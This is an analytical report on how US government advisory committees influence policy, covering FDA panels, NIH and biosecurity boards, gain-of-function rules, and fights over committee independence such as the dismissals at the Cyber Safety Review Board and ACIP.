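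Panels have since taken up several contentious products. In June, one unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, in line with the health secretary's agenda, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. The Moderna vote is more useful for studying influence because it went against the agency's earlier position.

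By September the FDA's public position had changed completely. In a press release about recruiting new members, FDA (2026) called advisory committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. The release quoted Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, but by December 1 the administration had again chosen Sara Brenner for the post (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). With so much turnover, the September statement is a poor guide to how often panels will meet in 2027.

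### Expert panels that do not vote

While advisory committees were meeting less often, the FDA began holding events it called expert panels. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counts five in 2025 and reports the FDA's position that FACA does not apply to them. At the first, in July 2025, speakers gave short presentations on hormone therapy for menopause. They did not deliberate or answer a common question, and the FDA did not screen them for conflicts of interest beforehand. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, later said the agency's decision to remove the boxed warnings from these drugs was "based on" the panel.

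In *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, Craven (2026) reports Daval and Kesselheim's argument that the FDA is using these panels to exploit a loophole in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the Act covers people who give advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA states on its website that individual panelists may offer recommendations, wording that may be intended to keep the panels outside the Act. Daval and Kesselheim think a court could still decide that the panels are in effect advisory committees. They add that the law requires the FDA to convene its committees on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals".

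Kanter agrees that the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing. A successful lawsuit might force the FDA to screen panelists and publish documents, but the agency could then keep using the panels to justify decisions it had already made.

Researchers cannot calculate an agreement rate for these panels because the panels do not vote. Before the panel met, Makary already wanted the hormone warning removed, and Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit and attended, said he had filled the panel with people who agreed with him. If so, the panel's advice matched the decision but probably had no influence on whether the FDA removed the warning.

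### The cost of overruling a panel

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its panel had voted almost unanimously against it. Members thought the drug did little to treat the disease. Three FDA advisers resigned within days. Forrest and colleagues report that a congressional investigation later called the review process "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

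The vote did not change the decision, so it had no influence in the strict sense, but it did help make the FDA answerable. Unusually, the agency wrote a detailed response to the panel's objections and published it in the medical review. The public warning, the later questions about why the agency ignored it, and the written answer give researchers all the evidence they need for the accountability half of step four.

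It is harder to determine how much of the trouble came from the vote itself. The weak trial results would have attracted critics even without a panel, and the investigation also examined how Biogen planned to sell the drug. Overruling a panel usually causes the FDA much less trouble. The agency approved nine other new drugs after negative votes between 2010 and 2021, and Craven describes the written defence of aducanumab as an exception to the agency's usual practice.

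The agency can also avoid the risk by not asking for a vote. Robert Califf, the commissioner under President Biden, pushed for fewer votes at the end of meetings and once suggested that panels might do better to deliberate without voting. He still considered the panels "an amazing system", and told KFF Health News that FDA staff find it extremely useful to hear what other experts think before they decide. A discussion without a vote could preserve that benefit, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell when the agency had rejected its panel's advice.

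## Delay between advice and rules: biosafety boards

The FDA has to decide on each drug, but officials who receive advice on a new rule can go years without accepting or rejecting it. American committees on dangerous biological research have published dated recommendations since the 1970s, and the government has turned several into policy, so the delay can be measured.

### A committee backed by grant money

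In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous an altered microbe might be if it escaped. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year. By 1976 the committee had published safety guidelines, as Resnik recounts in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024).

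The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, but NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, so a university that broke them could lose its grants. A company that took no NIH money could ignore them.

The advice became a rule quickly, partly because NIH received the advice and also controlled the grants, so no other department had to agree. The scientists bound by the rule also wanted one, because they had halted their own work and would have found it awkward to resume without one.

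The committee later also began reviewing proposals to treat patients by altering their genes. At first, NIH's approval depended on that review. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve these trials and kept the committee mainly for public discussion of novel ones. NIH narrowed the reviews again in 2016, then ended them in 2019 and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on broader questions about new biotechnology.

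This decline was arguably a success, because the FDA could still stop an unsafe trial and a second review of each proposal duplicated the agency's work. But the committee had discussed proposals in open meetings, while the FDA generally keeps applications to start trials confidential, so the public lost a chance to hear experts question a trial before it began.

### Local committees with a veto

The 1976 guidelines also required universities and other funded institutions to set up institutional biosafety committees. Each must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said the agency would not fund a proposal that the institution's committee had not approved.

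This veto comes from NIH guidelines, which cover only work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules. According to Resnik, most committees also review other dangerous work, such as collecting and storing deadly pathogens, although NIH does not require it. A committee may therefore have a federally backed veto over an experiment with a fairly harmless altered microbe, but only whatever authority its university gives it over one with a natural pathogen. Separate federal regulations cover the most dangerous natural agents.

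NIH has proposed to close this gap. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and cover all biohazards, including natural agents that cause human disease. The comment period ended on October 19, about 50 years after the original guidelines.

It used to be hard for outsiders to tell whether the local committees' veto had much effect. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post their committees' meeting minutes online, so a researcher could now count how often committees refuse a project or ask for changes. A low refusal rate would be ambiguous, because scientists may fix their plans before submitting them to a committee that can reject them.

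### The biosecurity board and the influenza papers

Anthrax attacks killed five people in 2001, and several published studies raised fears that terrorists could use the results. A National Research Council report recommended an advisory body on the subject, and the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the whole federal government. Only its outside experts vote, though officials from the health, defence, agriculture and other departments also sit on it. Its charter, on the NIH page of the same name, budgets about $147,000 a year, plus staff support of a fifth of one person's time, or roughly one day a week.

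In 2007 the board defined "dual-use research of concern" roughly as legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and it recommended a process for reviewing such work. The government did not adopt a policy on this research until March 2012.

The consequences of that delay became clear in late 2011, when the board had to consider two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The researchers had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the 2012 policy would have covered this research if it had been in force when the scientists proposed it.

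A review before funding might well have approved the experiments, but officials would have weighed the risks while they could still ask for changes. By the time the board saw the papers, the work was finished and the main question was how much of it to publish.

The board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details that could help someone misuse the results. It had no legal power over either journal. In January 2012, 39 scientists, including the papers' main authors, agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March, after considering revised versions of both papers, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other.

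Both papers then appeared in full. Counting only the March votes would show complete agreement between the board and the journals, but counting only the earlier advice would show none. Both counts would miss the board's most visible effect, which was to delay publication for months while the authors revised their papers. Resnik's timeline of the field includes only the later advice.

The board may also have helped cause the pause in research, which no official had the power to impose on all 39 scientists. The scientists attributed the pause to "intense public debate" about their studies. That debate included both the board's advice and alarm about the experiments themselves, and nobody can say whether the scientists would have stopped without the board.

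### How long each rule took

The table compares the board's three main sets of recommendations with the policies that followed. Each delay runs from the board's final report to the date the government issued the policy.

| Board's advice | Resulting policy | Months | What the government adopted | What it dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Federal policy on dual-use research, March 2012 | 57 | The board's definition and its call for a review process | Limited the policy to 15 listed agents and toxins |
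| May 2016 | White House guidance, January 2017 | 8 | A definition based on what the research would create, and most of the proposed funding criteria | Exempted vaccine and surveillance work, and kept the dual-use policy separate |
| May 2016 | Health department framework, December 2017 | 19 | The White House version of the above | Told reviewers to "consider" the criteria, which the guidance had required projects to satisfy |
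| March 2023 | Government-wide policy, May 2024 | 14 | An end to the exemptions, a merger with the dual-use policy, and coverage of moderately virulent pathogens | Removed a criterion against creating pathogens unlikely to cause a pandemic otherwise |

These figures depend on which start and end dates are used. The last delay was about 32 months if measured from September 2022, when the board presented preliminary recommendations, to May 2025, when the 2024 policy was due to take effect.

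The 2016 advice is the best evidence that the board influenced the content of the rules. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. The board proposed covering any research that was reasonably likely to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whatever organism the scientists started with. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used almost the same words in its guidance and told agencies that their reviews should be "generally aligned" with the board's approach.

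This is much stronger evidence than a general resemblance, but some of the ideas may have originated with officials. The board modelled its proposed review process on a framework the health department issued in 2013, and officials from the agencies concerned attended the board's meetings.

A small change in wording altered the board's advice on exemptions. The board had listed vaccine development and disease surveillance as work that would generally not need extra review, but it still wanted a review if such work would create a pathogen that met the definition. OSTP exempted both kinds of work outright. The board recommended removing the exemption in 2023, and the government removed it the next year, more than seven years after creating it.

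The criterion that the government dropped in 2024 barred scientists from creating a pathogen that was not a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important criterion. If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise without the research, studying it offers little protection, and creating it adds a new danger. The board had proposed only minor wording changes to two criteria, so the government removed a safeguard that its advisers had left in place. The practical effect may be small, since the 2024 policy still required the benefits of the research to justify the risks. But Epstein worries that researchers could use the possible long-term value of basic knowledge to justify almost any risk.

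### What set each rule in motion

The dispute over the influenza papers almost certainly prompted the government to act when it did, although the board's reports do not explain the timing. The 2007 advice had been available for more than four years when the dispute broke out, and the policy appeared in the same month as the board's final votes on the papers.

Laboratory accidents prompted the 2016 advice. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but the White House responded that October by pausing funding for certain research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked the board for recommendations, which took the board 19 months. During that time the National Academies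 held two symposia, and a contractor carried out a risk–benefit analysis.

That pause probably explains the shortest delay in the table. Researchers could not get their funding back until the government adopted a policy, so they wanted a decision, just as biologists had in the 1970s. The election may also have mattered, because a new administration might have restarted the process. OSTP published its guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office.

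COVID-19 and a bitter argument over research that NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology revived the subject. The health department reconvened the board in February 2022. That December, Congress ordered OSTP to establish or update a policy, about ten weeks before the board delivered its final report. The government would therefore have had to address the issue in some form even if the board had recommended nothing.

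In all these cases, events mostly determined when rules were adopted, and the board supplied much of their text. Advice that goes unused for years can still be valuable if it is ready when officials suddenly need a rule. The health department's 2013 framework gives some idea of what can happen without such advice. NIH drafted it after the influenza dispute and discussed it with flu researchers. It covered only H5N1, and within six months the department had to extend it to H7N9, another bird flu strain, which had begun killing people in China. The board's 2016 definition would not have needed an amendment for each new virus.

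Defenders of the system attribute the delays to careful work. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) argued that the government developed each policy in reaction to a perceived threat but that "none of them were assembled in haste". Carrie Wolinetz used to run the NIH office that supports the board, so she was partly defending her own work. Her description fits the 2016 process well but fits the 2007 advice poorly, because the final policy used a definition that the board had written almost five years earlier.

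No one knows whether the delays made anyone less safe. GAO reviewed the literature on research that makes pathogens more dangerous and found no source that definitely linked an illness or outbreak to such research. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed also identified none. The eighth believed that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", while other experts and many virologists consider a natural origin plausible or likely. Because experts disagree so much about this one event, researchers cannot estimate how many accidents an earlier rule would have prevented.

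### A review group that saw four projects

Under the 2017 framework, a group of officials in the health department reviewed risky proposals before the department funded them. The department could not fund a project that failed this review, so the group had a power that the biosecurity board lacks. But the group could block only the projects it reviewed, and it reviewed only four from 2017 to 2024.

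The review affected all four proposals. Reviewers approved two in 2018 after asking for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. A third, submitted in 2019, received funding only for the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The department did not fund the fourth, submitted in 2024.

All four came from NIH. At its institute for infectious diseases, which funds much of this research, an internal committee decides whether a proposal needs the department's review. The institute that may want to fund a project therefore also decides whether the department will check its risks. If the committee thinks a proposal qualifies, the researchers can accept the review, remove the risky work or submit a new proposal.

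Given those options, scientists may have dropped risky experiments to avoid the review, which would be a harmless explanation for the low number, but a survey that Epstein cites makes this harder to believe. In it, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of the kind covered by the framework. Unless many of them worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, most of this research was escaping review. If even 40 projects had qualified over those seven years, the group would have seen only a tenth of them.

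A similar decision lies behind the argument about Wuhan. In 2016, during the funding pause, NIH staff decided that the pause did not cover a grant for coronavirus research there. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, says that staff discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. Epstein thinks that the rules left room for judgment and that NIH was within its rights. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19. Whoever is right, the decision about what to send for review mattered more than the quality of the review.

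The group, which could block a project, also published little. The department's website describes the four projects in general terms. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department also disclose the reviewers' expertise and explain how they apply the criteria, but the department had not done so by December 2025. GAO cannot enforce its recommendations either, although federal departments have carried out 49 of the 58 it made on pathogen research over the past decade. The biosecurity board, which only advises, publishes its members' names and its reports, and normally votes in public.

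### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. NIH suspended the affected projects that June. Forty were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

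The order gave OSTP 120 days to produce the new policy. OSTP approved it on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late and about 14 and a half months after the order. That is slightly longer than the gap between the board's 2023 report and the 2024 policy, so consulting a board is evidently not the main reason these rules take so long.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if it could seriously harm society. The board had recommended reviewing the most dangerous research case by case, but the policy bans it. Agencies can still fund research that only might have such an outcome, once a new "independent third-party review body" has examined it.

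The new body will consist of officials and experts. It will make a recommendation and the funding agency will decide, so the body appears to be another advisory committee. If any of the experts come from outside the government, FACA would probably apply too.

As written, the policy corrects several weaknesses of the health department's group. Scientists must state in writing whether their work might qualify, and their institutions must certify the answer. The review body may then audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer. The body must also name its members and publish a yearly account of its recommendations. However, the agencies whose projects it reviews are responsible for setting it up, so it is less independent than the label "independent third-party" suggests.

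The policy required agencies to create the body by October 18, 2026, and to issue guidance to institutions by November 17. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own review committees. The research suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several "complex and subjective" ones with a single clear standard. But Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’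 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

The biosecurity board seems to have had no formal part in any of this. FACA would have required it to announce a meeting before giving advice, and in September 2026 NIH's page listed no meetings after November 21, 2024. The page still showed a charter due to expire in April 2026, so NIH may have stopped updating the page. Officials could also have consulted individual members privately. But a public board that had debated the most sweeping change in its field would normally have left minutes or a report.

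Some expert ideas reached the policy anyway. It defines research by its risks instead of by a list of pathogens, as the board had urged in 2016. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Epstein had pointed out that the 2024 policy did not cover pathogens created from scratch, which could include mirror organisms. Officials can read published articles without convening a committee, but they can also ignore articles with less public notice than a committee's advice.

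### Too cautious, too close or too easy to bypass

Some researchers think the board has been too cautious. In 2012 many scientists wanted both influenza papers published in full from the start. Two years later a group called Scientists for Science, which included the lead researchers on those papers, argued that such work could be done safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. The board's reversal gives these critics some support, but the board voted on revised papers, and a third of the voters still opposed publishing one of them in full.

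Others think the board is too close to the people whose work it advises on. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls for reviewers "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests". It supports the *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill that would create a board of specialists, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with the power to approve or refuse federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists such independent review and a ban among the options for Congress.

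The board depends on scientists from the field and on staff from NIH, the largest funder, but its record is less friendly to researchers than this suggests. In 2016 it wanted risky vaccine and surveillance work reviewed, but officials exempted that work. In 2023 it again asked for broader coverage. If board members do lean toward their colleagues, their calls for stricter rules deserve extra weight because they go against that bias.

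The best-supported complaint about the board is that the government can easily bypass it. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, proposed a new independent body to oversee this research. Gerald Parker, a co-author, had chaired the board during its 2022–2023 review, so at least one person who knew the board well wanted something stronger. A president who disliked the new authority could still neglect it by leaving its seats empty.

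That is close to what has happened to the existing board. Congress requires it by law, so the administration cannot simply abolish it. *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, in Scientific American, describes mass dismissals at other committees, but this one has shrunk with less notice. NIH's page lists five voting members out of a possible 25, so three would be a quorum. The charter suggests more than twenty fields that members might represent. One of the five current members works for a biotechnology company.

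The board's last listed assignment was to recommend ways to limit the risks from computer models used in biology, including AI tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the new policy requires OSTP to convene an interagency group to monitor that subject. If the group consists only of federal officials, it will be exempt from FACA.

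## Independence: appointment, conflicts of interest and dismissal

An administration that dislikes a committee's advice can leave the seats empty, as on the biosecurity board, or give them to people who agree with it. Independence is the freedom to give unwelcome advice without losing one's seat, one's budget or an outside interest. Different people control each of those, so a committee can be free of one pressure and exposed to another:

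- Independence from the appointing politician depends on how easily a president, minister or governor can choose and remove members.
- Independence from the regulated industry depends on whether members earn money from companies that their advice affects.
- Independence from the parent agency depends on how far the agency controls the committee's questions, staff, documents and budget.

Arizona's committee on self-driving cars, for example, had no company members but little independence from the governor or the departments it advised.

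### Rules that trade one kind of independence for another

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that this would make the committees more independent of the agency, since an adviser who needs its money may hesitate to criticize it. But grant holders are mostly university scientists, so the rule excluded many academics while leaving industry scientists eligible. It also gave Pruitt more vacancies to fill. A federal court struck down the rule in 2020, and the EPA dropped it.

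Keeping industry out might also mean that a panel knows less. The FDA's recent limits on company employees as panel members include an exception for expertise that only a regulated company has, but this exception leaves the agency to decide which conflicts to tolerate.

### Members' politics and the party in power

The best evidence of politicians' control over committees comes from campaign donations. Feinstein and Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on federal advisory committees in fiscal years 1997 to 2017, excluding grant-review panels. They matched 1,081 to a database that scores donors by the candidates and groups they give to. Most scores fall between −2 (liberal) and 2 (conservative).

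Members leaned left under Presidents Clinton and Obama and mostly right under George W. Bush. By the study's estimate, a president with Bush's politics appoints members who score about 0.61 further right than those appointed by a president with Obama's. That is close to the gap between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator. Members' scores did not follow the politics of the current Congress or of the Congress that created the committee. FACA requires balanced membership, but it evidently leaves presidents considerable discretion over whom to appoint.

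Donations are an imperfect guide to members' politics. The database covers only people with at least two recorded donations, so it misses 57 percent of the sample. The missing members may be less partisan, or they may have strong views but not donate. If their politics as a group did not change from one president to the next, the shift across the whole sample would be about 0.26, which is 43 percent of the 0.61 shift among members in the database. Donation rates also ranged from 22 percent at the Department of Transportation to 71 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission, so committees that draw on well-paid professions are probably overrepresented.

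A bigger problem is that party donations don't measure independence, because a Democrat appointed by a Democratic president may still tell the president that a plan is bad. It would be more useful to know how often members advise against the plans of the administration that appointed them, but committees that work by consensus have no votes to count.

Feinstein and Hemel also compared agencies' use of policy committees with a survey of career officials' political views. Agencies with liberal staff held about 14 more committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, while agencies with conservative staff held about seven fewer. The average was 24 meetings a year. The estimate of 14 is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval, about 3 to 28). The survey dates from 2007 and 2008, so the comparison also assumes that staff views changed little over two decades.

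Feinstein and Hemel conclude that political appointees use outside advisers as a counterweight to staff who disagree with them. Alternatively, an administration planning big changes at an agency may need more advice whatever the staff think. If Feinstein and Hemel are right, appointees get advisers who are independent of the agency's staff by choosing people who share the appointees' politics.

In April 1993 the Air Force's chief of staff told the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services that letting women fly bombers and fighters would be a mistake. The committee recommended opening combat aviation to women immediately, and Defense Secretary Les Aspin did so within days. Aspin had criticized the combat ban as a congressman, so the committee probably gave him support more than it changed his mind. Under George W. Bush the Pentagon let the committee's charter lapse, then revived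 the committee with at most 15 members, down from about 35, and six support staff, down from 30. The new charter also limited it to subjects that Pentagon officials specified.

In 2002 a committee on childhood lead poisoning seemed likely to recommend intervening at lower levels of lead in the blood. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson rejected three people CDC officials had nominated, including a researcher who had linked very low levels to learning deficits. One of the people he appointed instead had testified for manufacturers in lawsuits over lead paint. In 2005 the committee acknowledged harm below the existing threshold of 10 micrograms per decilitre but advised keeping it, partly because nobody had shown that intervening at lower levels worked. That was a respectable argument, but Thompson's choice of members made it hard to trust. A later committee without his appointees recommended a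 threshold of 5, and the government adopted it in 2012.

In 2015 the Obama administration appointed 14 people to advise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) on its detention centres for migrant families. Ten of them had recorded political donations, all to Democrats. According to one member, ICE tried to stop the committee from discussing some topics and restricted its access to documents, so the committee relied on court filings, outside groups and its members' experience. In October 2016 it called for an end to family detention except in rare cases. The Trump administration never convened the committee and let its charter expire.

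A politician's own advisers sometimes agree with career staff. Christine Todd Whitman, George W. Bush's first EPA administrator, asked a committee to check the career staff's findings on arsenic in drinking water. The committee affirmed the findings, and Whitman adopted the stricter limit.

### Officials as committee members

Officials on a committee have more to lose than outside advisers, who may lose their seats if they offend a minister but usually have jobs elsewhere. Superiors can order an official to support the department's position, reassign the official, or send someone else to the next meeting. Rank also matters on the committee, because a mid-level engineer is unlikely to contradict a governor's aide who is chairing the meeting.

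Career officials have a protection that outside advisers lack. Feinstein and Hemel point out that an agency head can dismiss advisers, or a whole committee, at will. Federal law, by contrast, is meant to shield civil servants from "arbitrary action, personal favoritism, or coercion for partisan political purposes". The law protects an official's job but not their committee seat, and it generally doesn't cover politically appointed agency heads, who often sit on committees made up of officials. It also doesn't rule out layoffs like the one that removed most of the staff who ran the FDA's panels in 2025.

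There is little evidence that officials on committees dissent in public. Arizona's committee kept no minutes of its second meeting, and New York City's task force reported disagreements without naming the members on each side. Officials' objections are easier to find where a procedure puts them on record. The FDA's published reviews, for example, show that its scientists opposed approving eteplirsen in 2016. But those scientists were doing their ordinary jobs and did not sit on the advisory panel.

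Officials can also put a committee at risk by speaking publicly. Thompson changed the lead poisoning committee's membership after a senior CDC scientist told reporters that the committee would probably recommend a lower threshold and that the CDC would probably agree. The biosecurity board avoids part of this problem by letting officials take part without voting, so they can supply information without having to choose between their own judgment and their department's position.

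### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyberattacks. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the next year. Officials from security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies sat with experts from technology and security companies, and a Homeland Security official chaired it. The officials had access to intelligence about the attackers, and the company experts knew how commercial systems fail. Members of both groups could have conflicts of interest, since a company expert might work for a competitor of the firm under review and an official's agency might have missed the attack.

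The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. The Biden administration asked Congress in 2023 to give the board a limited power to demand evidence, but Congress did not grant it.

The board still got results from Microsoft. In April 2024 it reported on a breach in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the US Commerce Department. It found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and had an inadequate security culture.

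The board's questions fairly clearly led Microsoft to correct its published explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft had realized that it had no evidence for the explanation, and corrected it in March 2024 after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. That May, the company promised to build the board's recommendations into its security programme and to tie part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. The programme had begun the previous November, so the board probably strengthened it but did not start it. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for the failures at a congressional hearing. Other companies might not have cooperated so readily, because few have as much government business to protect.

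On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman immediately dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to prioritizing national security (Defense One, *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, 2025). The dismissals included every member of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*.

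The review board was in the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, as reported in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. An anonymous source told a reporter that the inquiry was "dead". The department invited dismissed members to reapply, but on March 12 it gave notice that it was terminating discretionary committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

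Huffman's memo did not name the review board, so it is poor evidence that anyone meant to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry in particular. But saving money is a weak reason to end an investigation partway through, because the government gets no findings from work it has already paid for. The administration could have let the members finish the inquiry and then replaced them.

The dismissed members were largely silent about a week later, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Outside experts are not always freer to speak than officials, because they may work for companies that sell to the government or hope for another appointment.

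### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the CDC, but it is only partly advisory because the government cannot ignore all of its decisions. The CDC's director may reject a recommendation, but once the director adopts it, insurers must cover the vaccine. The committee also decides which vaccines the government buys for children through a programme that mainly serves low-income families.

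On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The committee was due to meet later that month, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. Kennedy said he wanted to restore public trust and insulate the committee's advice from conflicts of interest, Good Morning America reported. But the department's press release gave no details of any member's conflicts, according to Fierce Biotech's *RFK Jr.'s HHS ousts entire roster of CDC vaccine expert committee*.

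The department also objected that the Biden administration had appointed 13 of the members in 2024, which BioWorld reports would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. This complaint has some merit. If 17 members serve staggered four-year terms, about four seats should open each year, and filling 13 at once lets one president's appointees hold a majority for most of the next president's term. But Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, although he needed to replace only nine to choose a majority.

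The new committee voted to weaken recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, and the committee had no role in most of the changes. The heads of the NIH, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid gave the advice instead. All three were presidential appointees, and the president had already called for aligning the schedule with those of other developed countries. They were in effect an informal committee with no duty to deliberate in public.

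The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, District Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had probably violated FACA's balance requirement. Murphy's order, attached to the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), relies on an earlier appeals court ruling about the EPA's ban on grant holders. That ruling held that agencies must avoid "inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest".

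Murphy reviewed each new member and found that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the appointments, along with the committee's votes and the January changes.

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment harms nobody, because the committee's advice has no effect until the CDC's director adopts it. They add that Murphy should have suspended only enough members to restore balance, and that his approach would have judges checking advisers' credentials across the government. But Murphy thought the whole appointment process was tainted. A narrower order might not have helped much, since suspending only the nine members he found inadequate would have left six, probably too few to hold a meeting.

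At a hearing on October 6, some appeals judges doubted the order. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Chief Judge David Barron as saying it was hard to know what harm the suspension "was designed to address".

 By early November the appeal was apparently still undecided.

Meanwhile the committee has not met since the order, and federal vaccine policy has stalled. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, cites a new flu vaccine that the FDA approved after it tested well in older adults. In IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky lists other open questions, including whether to give babies an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. The infectious disease society that publishes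 IDSA Reporter is one of the plaintiffs, but the government's lawyers describe much the same standstill. They blame the judge, while the plaintiffs blame Kennedy's appointments.

Medical societies have published their own vaccine recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, calls these a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace the committee. The government's other vaccine panel was no substitute either. It last met in 2024, and Kennedy was still looking for members in August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The health department is accepting nominations for the immunization committee until December 31, but a new charter from June narrowed its role in recommending vaccines.

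### Whether a new government should replace its advisers

The argument for replacing advisers is that voters choose an administration, which can reasonably want advisers who share its aims. The driverless-taxi model partly supports this, because a committee conveys more of what it knows when its preferences are close to the decision-maker's. Feinstein and Hemel think appointing sympathetic members makes agencies more responsive to voters. Without some power to replace members, an outgoing president could also fill every seat and leave a successor with the old advisers.

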